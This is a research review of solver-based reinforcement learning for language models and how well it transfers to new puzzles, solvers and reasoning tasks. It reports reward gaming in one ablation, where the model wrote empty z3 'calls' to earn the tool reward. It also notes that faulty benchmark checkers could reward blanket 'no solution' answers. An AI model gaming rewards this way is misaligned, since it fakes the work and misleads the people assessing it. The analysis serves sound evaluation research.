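On SATBench, SAT-RL removed 83% of the errors that remained after ordinary tool training, compared with 23% on Enigmata. It beat the larger commercial models on SATBench, but they scored well above it on Enigmata, with 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

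### Where the advantage comes from

The last column of this table converts the difference between the two trained models into a number of puzzles.

| Category | Puzzles | Base model | Ordinary tool training | SAT-RL | SAT-RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 402 | 18.4% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 93 |
| Grid | 539 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 53.4% | 80 |
| Crypto | 120 | 15.0% | 77.5% | 100% | 27 |
| Search | 320 | 23.8% | 41.6% | 45.6% | 13 |
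| Arithmetic | 120 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 100% | 9 |
| Graph | 220 | 37.3% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 8 |
| Logic | 180 | 45.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% | −1 |

Sequential and Grid account for three quarters of SAT-RL's lead over ordinary tool training. Sequential consists mostly of sliding-tile puzzles, and Grid includes Sudoku and similar puzzles. In Grid, ordinary tool training made the model slightly worse than the base model, so about 22 of the 80 puzzles only make up for that loss. In the other five categories combined, accuracy was 35.5% for the base model, 63.5% after ordinary tool training and 69.4% after SAT-RL. Ordinary tool training produced 28 of the 34 percentage points gained there.

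In the Logic category, SAT-RL solved 149 problems and ordinary tool training solved 150. This is surprising because the category contains FOLIO questions, zebra puzzles and Knights and Knaves, whose worded conditions most resemble those in SATBench. Many of these puzzles may be small enough for a short Python program to try every possibility, in which case a solver adds nothing. Some FOLIO answers also depend on facts that the text leaves out, which may have limited both models to about the same score.

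SAT-RL's lead was 5 points on easy puzzles and 15 points on both medium and hard ones. A solver should help more as the search grows, so this pattern fits the idea that the model benefits from real solver use. The support is weak because the mix of puzzles may differ between the three levels.

A Star Battle puzzle that the model solved shows what successful transfer can look like. The model had to place one star in each row and column of a 7 × 7 grid so that no two stars touched. Its first PySAT program required a star in every row but also ruled out every cell, so the solver found no solution. That would have been a possible answer to a SATBench puzzle, but here the model had been told that a solution exists. It concluded that its constraints were wrong, rewrote them and solved the puzzle. Training on yes-or-no questions had not prevented it from treating "no solution" as a sign of an error.

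### Overlap with the warm-up

Some of Enigmata's puzzles are of kinds the model trained on. Sudoku and magic squares, two of the 16 warm-up types, make up three of Enigmata's 36 kinds and 180 of its 1,901 puzzles.

Other Enigmata puzzles closely resemble ones in the warm-up. Star Battle is much like N-Queens, in which the solver places one queen in each row so that no two attack each other. The two kinds of Skyscraper puzzle add clues to the rule for Latin squares, also in the warm-up, that every symbol appears once in each row and column. These three kinds contribute another 180 puzzles, so two thirds of the Grid category either appeared in the warm-up or closely resembles something that did. The travelling salesman problem is similarly close to Enigmata's two kinds of Hamiltonian puzzle, in which the solver must find a route that visits every point of a network once.

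If SAT-RL's whole lead in Grid came from this overlap, the overlap would explain about 4 of the 12 points. The true figure could be smaller, since the model may also have improved on the unrelated grids. Sun and Meel report scores by category, not by kind of puzzle, so the effect cannot be calculated exactly.

### Errors in the benchmark

Some of Enigmata's answer-checking programs are also faulty. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, found faults in the programs for 13 of the 36 kinds of puzzle, which make up 740 (39%) of the puzzles in Sun and Meel's test. They corrected Enigmata before training on it, but published the corrections a month after SAT-RL, so the SAT-RL scores probably reflect these faults.

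The fault that most affects the 12-point comparison is in the sliding-tile puzzles, where the player moves numbered tiles into order through one empty space. Half of all arrangements are impossible to solve. In the fifteen-tile version, two sign errors in the solvability test let 3,070 impossible boards into a set of 6,024, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the points. Xu and colleagues found that the generators for all four kinds of sliding-tile puzzle failed to work out from the board whether it was solvable.

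These four kinds make up 240 of the 402 Sequential puzzles. If half of those 240 were impossible, a model could score 120 points by always answering "no solution", which is more than SAT-RL's lead of 93 in that category. Training on SATBench, where half of the answers are "no", might encourage such answers. The lead could also come from programs that find the right moves. Checking the model's answers would settle this, because only a list of moves shows that the model solved the board.

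Other faults would have lowered scores. The checking program for magic squares rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers because it did not allow negative numbers. For two other kinds of puzzle, the checking program accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. But in two arithmetic games it accepted operations that the rules forbid, so the perfect score for Arithmetic may be slightly too high. Most of these faults affect both trained models, but they may not affect both scores equally if the models give different kinds of answer.

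### What the ablations separate

Sun and Meel also removed parts of the recipe one at a time. The table shows results for the 9B model on SATBench, with the share of formulas that were equivalent to the reference.

| Recipe | Correct answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SAT-RL | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Without the warm-up | 54.9% | 48.1% |
| Without the equivalence reward | 91.2% | 80.6% |
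| Without randomly required solvers | 97.0% | 93.9% |

Removing the warm-up lowered accuracy the most, to 54.9%. Sun and Meel compare this to random guessing, but the model probably gave no readable answer, or answered "I don't know", in many of the attempts where it didn't write an equivalent formula. If nearly every equivalent formula led to a right answer, the model was right in only about 13% of those attempts, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

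Without the warm-up, SAT-RL also did much worse than ordinary tool training, which reached 83.5%. The solver-specific rewards are not enough on their own, because a model that can hardly write a working solver program rarely earns the equivalence reward. Ordinary tool training lets the model use whatever code it already writes well.

Removing the equivalence reward led the model to exploit the reward for using a tool. Some of its "solver calls" contained only this:

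```python
from z3 import *
print('z3 imported')
```

This program runs and uses the required package, so it gets the 0.1 tool reward without stating any constraints. Like the small format reward in WARP, this 0.1 can matter more than its size suggests, because it is the only difference in reward between attempts that all give the right answer in the right format. With the equivalence reward, an empty call misses a whole point.

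The exploitation was partial, since four fifths of the formulas were still equivalent. But at least a tenth of all attempts gave a right answer without an equivalent formula, so checking only the final answers would miss much of the problem.

Only the last ablation has an Enigmata score. When the prompt stopped requiring a random solver, the model used Z3 for more than 99% of its calls. Its SATBench accuracy barely changed, but its Enigmata accuracy fell from 59.9% to 52.7%. This suggests that about 7 of the 12 points depend on practising with several solvers, although one model from each recipe is weak evidence. It also shows that models can score about the same on familiar puzzles but differ on new ones.

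The most useful missing result is the Enigmata score of the model after the warm-up alone. A high score would mean that most of the transfer came from the warm-up's 1,260 varied examples and very little from reinforcement learning on SATBench. A score for a model given the warm-up and then ordinary tool training would be equally useful, because it would isolate the effect of the solver-specific rewards.

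### Withholding whole kinds of problem

A stricter way to measure transfer is to train a model on some kinds of problem and test it on others. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* with Qwen3 models that reason without tools. They trained the models on 637 problems, including number games, mazes, Hamiltonian puzzles and competition mathematics. Nearly half the problems were unsolvable, and solvers and other exact programs determined which of the puzzles had solutions. The researchers then tested the models on two kinds of puzzle absent from the training data, zebra puzzles and the sliding puzzle with eight tiles.

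Correctly solving a problem or correctly declaring it unsolvable earned 1 point. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable lost 0.5 points. This penalty keeps the model from calling problems unsolvable too readily. Suppose the model assigns probability p to a problem being unsolvable, and can solve one in ten of the solvable ones. An attempt earns 0.1 × (1 − p) points on average, while answering "unsolvable" earns p − 0.5 × (1 − p). The attempt is better when p is below 0.375. Without the penalty, that threshold would be 0.09.

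The table shows the percentages before and after training. "Detected" is the share of unsolvable problems that the model recognised.

| Test problems | 4B: solved | 4B: detected | 1.7B: solved | 1.7B: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds used in training | 43.4 → 69.4 | 38.8 → 87.5 | 23.0 → 25.5 | 41.7 → 76.4 |
| Eight-tile puzzle | 21.6 → 26.4 | 0 → 15.8 | 0.8 → 1.2 | 0 → 1.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 2.0 → 8.8 | 69.0 → 87.0 | 9.0 → 5.3 | 36.0 → 47.3 |

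The 4B model gained 26 points on familiar kinds of problem and about 6 points on new ones. The 1.7B model got worse at zebra puzzles.

The zebra puzzle results do not clearly support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the ability to verify solvability transferred to the new tasks. A model that called every zebra puzzle unsolvable would detect 100% of the unsolvable ones and solve none of the others. The 4B model's scores of 87.0% and 8.8% are not far from that. The result would be convincing if the model rarely called solvable puzzles unsolvable, but the held-out scores do not include that error rate.

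Leaving a type of problem out of the training data can also weaken a model's ability to handle it. When Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on solvable problems, its detection rate for unsolvable ones fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. A model trained only on solvable puzzles may learn to assume that every puzzle has a solution.

### More kinds of problem, and more wordings

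Training on more kinds of problem seems to help models solve new kinds. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem and check the answers. The problems range from sorting and Sudoku to integration, and the models had to solve them without running code. The researchers withheld 50 kinds at random and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Accuracy on the withheld kinds rose steadily with the number of kinds used in training.

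This random split is a fairer test of transfer than Enigmata is for SAT-RL, because it covers many new kinds of puzzle and nobody chose them to suit the method. It can still put closely related kinds, such as two about routes through a network, in both the training and test sets. If variety in the training puzzles matters as much for models that use a solver, SAT-RL's 16 warm-up types may have contributed more to its transfer than the 1,575 SATBench puzzles, which are all of one kind.

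Some of the variety in training problems can come from combining existing ones. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), models trained on combinations of 50 kinds of problem did about as well as models trained on 300 kinds without combining them. Combining problems takes less work than writing new generators because a program can produce thousands of combinations automatically.

Changing only the wording of a problem can limit transfer. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the same SAT formulas in four formats: mathematical notation, the compact number format that SAT solvers read, and two kinds of story about cookies. Even before any training, the reasoning model QwQ-32B could find the largest number of clauses that can be true together for 64% of the formulas in mathematical notation, but for only 36% of the same formulas written as stories. Reinforcement learning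 with rewards from a SAT solver improved performance on the training tasks and on more complex formulas, but transfer between the four formats remained weak.

These models had to reason through the formulas without a solver. A model that writes solver programs might be less sensitive to wording, since the solver receives the same constraints whichever story they came from. The model would still have to extract the constraints from each story, and SATBench provides little practice at that because its "either … or" sentences are so uniform.

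Longer training can weaken transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), models trained on two sets of logic puzzles got much better at puzzles and often at mathematics, but the effect on programming was inconsistent. In one case, performance outside the training domain improved and then declined, which the researchers attribute to the fixed format of the training data. Combining the two sets of puzzles reduced the decline. A single measurement of transfer could therefore show a gain or a loss, depending on when training stopped.

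The Enigmata benchmark tests transfer to new kinds of puzzle only if a model hasn't trained on its puzzle types. ByteDance Seed trained a 32B model on those types, so that model's Enigmata score measures progress on familiar kinds. *Enigmata* also reports that the model beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, but the model's training included ARC-AGI problems too.

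### What a clean test would hold out

For a clean test of solver-based training, researchers would group puzzles by their constraints instead of their names. Sudoku, Latin squares and Skyscraper would form one group because they all require each symbol to appear once in every row and column. Route puzzles would form a second group, and sliding tiles and other puzzles solved by a sequence of moves would form a third. Researchers would then remove one whole group from the warm-up, the reinforcement learning and any examples in the prompt.

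The form of the answer also matters. SAT-RL's warm-up includes deciding whether a solution exists, finding one, and counting them, so testing on Enigmata can't show whether a model trained only to decide can also find a solution. One version of the experiment should therefore train on only one of the three forms.

At least three models would need to start from the same base and go through the same warm-up. One would stop there, one would continue with ordinary tool training, and one with the solver-specific rewards. The last two should have the same prompts, including the same list of variables. Then a difference between those two on the withheld puzzles could not come from the warm-up or from learning the answer format.

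Researchers should test models on equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable puzzles of each kind and report errors on both. The checking programs should test the rules of the puzzle directly, as Xu and colleagues' corrected versions do. It would also help to publish how many answers the grader could read and how many programs were faithful for each kind of puzzle, so that readers can easily recognise a gain that came only from more readable answers.

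Such an experiment would cost less than $5,000 at $1 per GPU-hour, not counting the warm-ups and the evaluation. Sun and Meel trained the 9B model in about 24 hours on eight mid-range GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Withholding each of four groups in turn, with two kinds of reinforcement learning and three runs of each, would take 24 such runs, or about 4,600 GPU-hours.

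## Transfer to another solver or modelling language

A company may switch solvers because a licence expires or another solver handles its problems faster. A language model that has learned to formalise problems should then need to learn only the new solver's commands, but one that has mainly memorised the old commands will lose the benefit of most of its training.

Most of the evidence comes from optimisation modelling, where the goal is to find the best valid solution. The language model chooses the variables, writes the constraints and adds an objective, which is the quantity the solver should minimise or maximise.

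### One problem for two solvers

Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, give a small example. A golf course has golf carts, which carry four guests each, and pull carts, which carry one. At most 60% of the carts may be golf carts. The task is to carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. Here is a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver:

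```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB
m = gp.Model()
x = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER, lb=0)    # golf carts
y = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER, lb=0)    # pull carts
m.addConstr(4*x + y >= 80)
m.addConstr(3*y >= 2*x)                  # at most 60% golf carts
m.setObjective(x + y, GRB.MINIMIZE)
m.optimize()
print(m.objVal)                          # 29.0
```

And here is the same formalisation for Google's OR-Tools:

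```python
from ortools.linear_solver import pywraplp
s = pywraplp.Solver.CreateSolver("SCIP")
x = s.IntVar(0, s.infinity(), "golf")
y = s.IntVar(0, s.infinity(), "pull")
s.Add(4*x + y >= 80)
s.Add(3*y >= 2*x)
s.Minimize(x + y)
s.Solve()
print(s.Objective().Value())             # 29.0
```

If x is the number of golf carts and y the number of pull carts, the 60% rule is x ≤ 0.6(x + y), which simplifies to 2x ≤ 3y. The best plan uses 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts. Deriving the constraint and recognising that carts come in whole numbers take the same reasoning for either solver, and only the commands differ.

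### Training on the solver's result

Guan and colleagues introduced OMSO, a reinforcement learning method that needs only problems and their optimal values, not example programs. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems, in a single pass on four GPUs. The model made eight attempts at each problem. In each attempt, it reasoned about the formalisation and then wrote a program, which had 10 seconds to run.

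Each attempt could earn up to 2 points, one for format and one for the answer. The format point was made up of 0.125 for each of four tags that appeared exactly once and 0.5 for having them in the right order. The answer point required the program to run and return the known optimum to within 0.0001. GRPO then compared the eight attempts. The format score levelled off early in training, while the answer score kept rising.

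Averaged over five test sets, accuracy with Gurobi rose from 42.3% to 60.5%. The same base model reached 59.4% with ORLM, an earlier method that trains a model to imitate complete solutions, including reasoning and code.

However, prompting the base model to reason before writing code achieved most of OMSO's gain without training. In a separate comparison, the base model averaged 56.6% with this prompt, so training added only about 4 points.

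### From Gurobi to OR-Tools

To test transfer, Guan and colleagues took the model trained with Gurobi, changed the solver's name in the prompt to OR-Tools, and ran the resulting programs in OR-Tools. They also trained a separate copy of the base model with OR-Tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The hardest sets are the complex MAMO problems and IndustryOR, which contains industrial problems.

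| Test set | Gurobi: trained with Gurobi | OR-Tools: base model | OR-Tools: trained with Gurobi | OR-Tools: trained with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 84.1 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| MAMO, easy | 88.2 | 53.8 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| MAMO, complex | 36.2 | 18.5 | 22.3 | 16.1 |
| OptiBench | 63.0 | 40.9 | 54.3 | 52.5 |
| IndustryOR | 31.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| Average | 60.5 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 51.9 |

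The model trained with Gurobi did about as well in OR-Tools as the model trained with OR-Tools, and it was ahead on four of the five sets. Switching from Gurobi to OR-Tools still lowered its accuracy by 8 points. Transfer was weakest on the complex MAMO problems, where accuracy fell from 36.2% to 22.3%, only 4 points above the base model. Training directly with OR-Tools made the model slightly worse on that set, so the difficulty may be writing large programs for OR-Tools rather than the transfer itself. On IndustryOR, the transferred model solved only four more problems out of 100 than the base model.

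In OR-Tools, the model trained with Gurobi scored 14 points higher on average than the base model. In Gurobi, the base model gained about the same amount just by reasoning before writing code. The study didn't test the base model with this reasoning step in OR-Tools, so the trained model's gain there may come mainly from a habit of working out variables and constraints first. That habit is useful with any solver, but a sentence in the prompt might produce it too.

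The model trained with ORLM averaged 3.2% in OR-Tools, down from 59.4% in Gurobi. Guan and colleagues conclude that imitating reference programs ties a model to one solver's commands. The drop is so large that the model may have kept writing for the solver it was trained on, whatever the prompt specified. In that case, it would have lost the ability to follow instructions about which solver to use, but not necessarily any skill at formalising problems. Checking which package its programs import would show whether this happened.

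### A solver the base model could not use

Guan and colleagues also tested COPT, a commercial solver that rarely appears in language models' training data. The base model solved none of the problems with it, so reinforcement learning had no correct solutions to reward. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on 100 examples. Another language model had produced these examples by translating Gurobi programs using COPT's documentation, and the researchers kept only translations that returned the right answer.

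After those 100 examples, the model averaged 56.8%. Reinforcement learning with COPT then raised this to 60.8%, with gains on all five test sets. The scores with Gurobi were very close and also rose by about 4 points, from 56.6% for the base model when it reasoned first to 60.5% after training. The base model could apparently formalise most of these problems already and lacked only COPT's commands.

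The study did not test whether documentation could replace the 100 examples. A page or two in the prompt might have worked as well, as Ishay and Lee's short guide did for answer set programming.

### A larger loss with Pyomo

Models trained on solver outcomes cannot always switch languages. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) describes SIRL, an earlier method that also trained Qwen2.5-7B with Gurobi and without example programs. SIRL rewards the model for following the required format, writing code that runs and finding the right optimum. A second training stage adds a bonus for correct programs that use advanced techniques, such as constraints that apply only when a yes-or-no variable is true.

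*PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this model in Gurobi and in Pyomo, a Python library that can pass the same formalisation to many different solvers. The model's average accuracy across eight test sets fell from 66.8% in Gurobi to 44.5% in Pyomo. (The published average for Pyomo is 36.8%, but this doesn't match the eight scores it summarises.) On NLP4LP, a set of mostly simple problems, accuracy barely changed, from 94.4% to 93.3%. On the complex MAMO problems, it fell from 79.3% to 2.7%. The prompts in the two tests may have differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

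The result weakens Guan and colleagues' explanation for the success of OMSO, which is that rewarding outcomes teaches the structure of problems, while imitation teaches commands. SIRL also rewards outcomes, but its model still lost most of its ability on the hardest problems. A reward from one solver favours whatever works in that solver, including shortcuts that other solvers don't have. Larger models may lose less ability, since a 32B model trained with SIRL solved 70.3% of the complex MAMO problems in Pyomo.

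Two remedies seem promising. One is to vary the solver during training, as Sun and Meel did in SAT-RL. Guan and colleagues describe how OMSO could do this, but in their experiments they trained with one solver at a time. The other is to let the model run its code and read the errors, so that it can correct unfamiliar commands. Lu and colleagues trained a 4B model this way in Pyomo, and its average rose from 36.3% to 69.7%, with access to the same tools before and after training. Most of the failures it learned to avoid were crashes. Lu and colleagues did not test whether this repair skill transfers to another language.

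### How much the target syntax matters

The choice of language affects accuracy even without training. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had open-weight models write true/false constraints in five forms. The lowest-level form is DIMACS, the compact number format that SAT solvers read. The others are formulas written in words and the Python libraries PySAT, CPMpy and SymPy.

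Suppose variables 1, 2 and 3 stand for Ann sitting in chairs 1, 2 and 3. In DIMACS, "Ann takes exactly one chair" needs four clauses, each ending in 0:

```
1 2 3 0
-1 -2 0
-1 -3 0
-2 -3 0
```

In CPMpy, it takes one line, and the library works out the clauses:

```python
a1 + a2 + a3 == 1
```

The prompts listed the variables and their meanings, so the models only had to write the constraints, and they could correct syntax errors. The F1 score compares the solutions of the model's formula with those of a reference. In the seating plan, a formula that omits "Cy is not in chair 1" allows three seatings. Two of the three are valid, so precision is 2/3, and no valid seating is missing, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.8.

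The table shows the average F1 on three sets. The first is the researchers' own and includes Sudoku and traffic rules. The second contains 85 combinatorial problems, and the third is the solvable half of SATBench, which is also the source of SAT-RL's training puzzles.

| Form | auto-nesy-bench | DCPBench | SATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIMACS | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Formulas in words | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
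| PySAT | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| CPMpy | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| SymPy | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

Libraries did best on the first two sets, even though DIMACS produced the fewest syntax errors on all three. With DIMACS, the model has to expand every rule into clauses by itself. SATBench puzzles are already lists of "or" conditions, so a library has little to expand, and copying the conditions as formulas worked best there.

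Stronger models depended less on the form, at least on easy problems. On SATBench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.96 across all forms and prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.008, while Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.19. On the two harder sets, the form still mattered for GPT-OSS-120B, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

Accuracy may drop after a change of language because the model failed to carry over what it learned, or because the new language is harder for anyone to write. Comparing the trained model with the base model in both languages helps separate these causes.

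### New classes of problem

In *ConstraintLLM*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how well fine-tuning works for problems from other sources. They used constraint programming, whose languages offer ready-made constraints for common patterns, such as `AllDifferent` for values that must not repeat. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 10,000 examples, made mostly by varying problems set aside from their benchmark, IndusCP. The training used no solver reward, and all the programs were written with one Python library, PyCSP3.

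Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on the 140 IndusCP test problems from 8.3% to 12.3%. It also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on three sets from other sources: linear optimisation problems, logic grids and puzzles about the order of objects. The similar gains suggest that the model mainly became better at writing PyCSP3, which helps with every kind of problem.

The full system did much better because it also retrieves worked examples and corrects failed programs. It first lists the types of constraint that a problem seems to need, then finds solved problems with similar lists. Similarity is the number of types the lists share divided by the number that appear in either. A factory scheduling problem may therefore match a nurse rostering problem even though their texts have little in common. With four retrieved examples and four rounds of correction, the fine-tuned model reached 40.0% on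 IndusCP. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without this fine-tuning, reached 57.8% in the same system.

A further search through alternative programs raised the fine-tuned model's score to 51.3%. The search ranks programs by how many test cases they pass, so if the same cases determine the final score, the 51.3% is too high.

In the most direct test of new problem classes, the system could retrieve examples only from IndusCP while it solved problems from two other sets. Accuracy was 92.2% on linear optimisation and 94.0% on the ordering puzzles, compared with 95.2% and 96.0% with examples from the problem's own set. Examples that share constraints with a problem were nearly as useful as examples from its own set. Both sets are fairly easy, though, since the base model solved about 80% of each without any examples.

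Shi and colleagues also cite the system's 83% accuracy on manufacturing problems, for which it had few examples to retrieve, as evidence of generalisation. That category has only four problems. The system failed on all four cryptography problems, which have many more constraints and rely on specialist knowledge.

Knowledge of ready-made constraints does not always carry over to another language, because the same name can have different meanings. In PyCSP3, `Circuit` allows a round trip to skip some cities, whereas in MiniZinc, `circuit` requires a visit to every city and `subcircuit` allows skipping. A language model that reuses a familiar name could write a program that runs but solves a different problem.

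### A wrong formalisation with the right optimum

Rewards based on the optimal value cannot detect every mistake. Suppose a model misreads the 60% rule and requires the number of pull carts to be at least 60% of the number of golf carts, or y ≥ 0.6x. This allows golf carts to make up as much as 62.5% of the total, rather than 60%. With 80 guests, the optimum is still 29 carts, so the model's program earns the full reward. With 800 guests, the program returns 279 carts, but the correct answer is 287.

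If the wrong program were translated from Gurobi to OR-Tools, it would give 29 again. Agreement between solvers shows that the two programs match, but not that either correctly represents the problem in the text.

Guan and colleagues score their tests even more leniently than they reward answers in training, accepting any answer within 5% of the reference. The wrong answer of 279 would pass. So would a program that allows fractions of a cart, since its optimum of 28.57 is 1.5% below 29, although the training reward would reject that program. Annotators who examined 516 answers to OptiBench problems before and after training found that errors in defining variables, such as allowing fractions, fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. The test scores may therefore understate what the model learned.

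The same annotators found much less improvement in the model's reasoning about constraints. They judged it correct in 24.6% of answers before training and 26.4% after, although the model got the right optimum for 63% of the OptiBench problems. Many answers must therefore have reached the right value with reasoning that left out or misstated a condition. Sometimes the code included a condition that the reasoning had missed, and sometimes the condition made no difference to the optimum.

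A review of finished programs suggests a much lower error rate. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, checked 359 formalisations that had returned the right value and found only 4 unfaithful. All 359 came from DeepSeek V4 Flash without special training. The share could be higher in a model trained on this reward, because the reward also reinforces unfaithful formalisations that return the right value. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their reward but did not measure how often it occurs.

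The reward fails completely on problems with no objective, such as the seating plan, because a solver returns a constant, usually 0, for any formalisation that has a solution (*ORGEval*, 2025). A reward for such problems has to check the values of the variables or compare the formalisation with a reference, as the equivalence check does.

For problems with an objective, changing the numbers can expose errors without a reference. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives tests from the role each number plays in the text. In the golf problem, 60% is an upper limit, so raising it cannot increase the number of carts needed. If the limit rises to 90%, the correct optimum falls from 29 to 23. In the wrong program, the constraint becomes y ≥ 0.9x and the optimum rises to 32, which proves the program is wrong.

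A full set of these tests takes about 25 solver calls of a few milliseconds each, fast enough to use in a training reward. Passing them does not prove that a program is faithful, because a program with certain errors can still respond to every change in the expected direction. The tests also depend on reading each number's role correctly from the text, so a misreading could make them reject a correct program.

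## Transfer to reasoning without a solver

Without a solver, a model has to do the search itself as well as read the problem. Some of the methods described earlier improve this unaided reasoning on the kinds of problems used in training. For example, SPRING's models solved more zebra puzzles without a solver after training on zebra puzzles. It is less clear whether training on formally checked problems makes a model better at mathematics, programming or other kinds of logic without a solver.

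In *Logic-RL*, an early attempt, Xie and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, whose answers a program can check. They reported gains in mathematics that levelled off as training continued. These puzzles become harder with more characters or more complex statements. Later that year, *SATURN* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) replaced them with SAT formulas, which allow finer control over difficulty.

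### Making SAT problems of a chosen difficulty

Each SATURN problem has k variables and l clauses, with n literals in every clause. The generator works backwards from a solution:

1. It gives every variable a random value, true or false.
2. It picks n variables for a clause.
3. It negates some of them at random, but only in ways that keep the clause true under the hidden solution.
4. It repeats this until it has l clauses, then shuffles them.

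Suppose the hidden solution makes A and D true and B false, and a clause uses these three variables. Each variable can be negated or not, which gives eight possible clauses. Only "not A, or B, or not D" is false under the hidden solution, so the generator picks one of the other seven.

The model answers with one digit per variable, such as 10110, inside a box. Any values that make every clause true count as correct, so a program can check the answer by substitution, without a SAT solver. The model never practises recognising an impossible problem, because every formula has a solution.

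Liu and colleagues estimate difficulty as

D = log₂ k + 2 log₂ l − n + k/n.

A problem gets harder with more clauses and easier with longer ones, because a longer clause is easier to satisfy. With five variables and three literals per clause, increasing the number of clauses from five to thirteen raises D from 5.6 to 8.4. The formula is a rule of thumb that accounted for between 50% and 75% of the variation in four models' success across difficulty levels.

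The curriculum uses this control to keep the problems from becoming too hard for the model. Before each round, the model attempts 40 new problems. If the smaller model solves at least half of them at the first attempt, or the larger model at least three quarters, the generator adds clauses. Otherwise the model trains on 250 more problems with GRPO and tries again. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an unreadable one −1, so moving from an unreadable answer to a readable but wrong one raises the score as much as moving from a wrong answer to a correct one.

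Liu and colleagues trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained the 7B model on only 1,000 problems, 500 with thirteen clauses and then 500 with fifteen.

### Results on SAT problems

The table shows the percentage of problems solved per attempt before and after training. The third column is an estimate of how often a random string of digits would be correct.

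| Variables, clauses | Literals per clause | Random string | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 3 | about 50% | 36.7 → 70.3 | – |
| 5, 13 | 3 | about 20% | – | 53.9 → 89.5 |
| 5, 20 | 3 | about 10% | 3.3 → 7.8 | 19.2 → 66.4 |
| 7, 40 | 3 | about 2% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 8.6 |
| 8, 40 | 5 | about 30% | 4.4 → 12.9 | 12.3 → 19.2 |
| 7, 40 | 6 | about 50% | 10.6 → 29.0 | 24.4 → 36.4 |

The guessing rates are high because most of these formulas have many solutions. A clause with three literals rules out one eighth of possible answers, so five such clauses leave about (7/8)⁵ = 51% of them. A clause with six literals rules out only 1/64, so forty of those still leave about half.

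The 1.5B model started below the guessing rate on the easiest problems, so it must often have failed to finish or give a readable answer. Some of its gain there therefore came from learning to do those two things. The 7B model clearly learned more than that. With twenty clauses, guessing rarely works, and its score more than tripled on problems larger than any in its training. But in the last two rows, both trained models still did worse than random strings would.

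### Results in mathematics and programming

This training included no mathematics or code for either model. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with one attempt per question. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Test | Questions | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 13 → 17 | 30 → 29 |
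| AMC 2022 and 2023 | 83 | 54 → 61 | 67 → 71 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 418 → 423 | 466 → 475 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 60 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 16.4 → 17.4% | 35.4 → 37.7% |
| Average of the five scores | – | 43.4 → 48.2% | 61.7 → 63.4% |

If answers varied independently, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of up to about 2.5 points. The 1.5B model's gain is about twice that, so it is probably real. The 7B model's gain is smaller than the standard error. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much the results vary between runs.

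The gain for the 7B model also depends on the training recipe. Liu and colleagues tested ten versions of the recipe on these benchmarks, and the 63.4% is the highest average. Two versions left the model more than 6 points worse than before training. One of them, which started directly with fifteen clauses, lowered the average to 53.5%. A third stage of the curriculum raised the 7B model to 64.8% but lowered the 1.5B model to 46.9%.

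The 1.5B model gained more in mathematics than the 7B model, even though it learned much less about SAT. If better search were the main thing that transferred, the 7B model should have benefited more, although it also had less room to improve. Training may have taught the models to finish on time and put the answer in a box, a format that mathematics benchmarks commonly use. This would help the weaker model more. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that SAT problems teach a model to check its own work. In one of their examples, the trained 7B model notices an inconsistency in a small test case and rechecks it, while the original model dismisses the inconsistency and answers wrongly. A few chosen examples cannot show how often this happens. Training a copy of the model with the same reward on problems that need no search would separate the two explanations.

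### Comparison with other training tasks

Liu and colleagues also trained three models with Logic-RL's puzzles. The table shows averages over the same five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | Logic-RL (5,000 puzzles) | SATURN (500 to 1,000 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 32.5% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 49.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |

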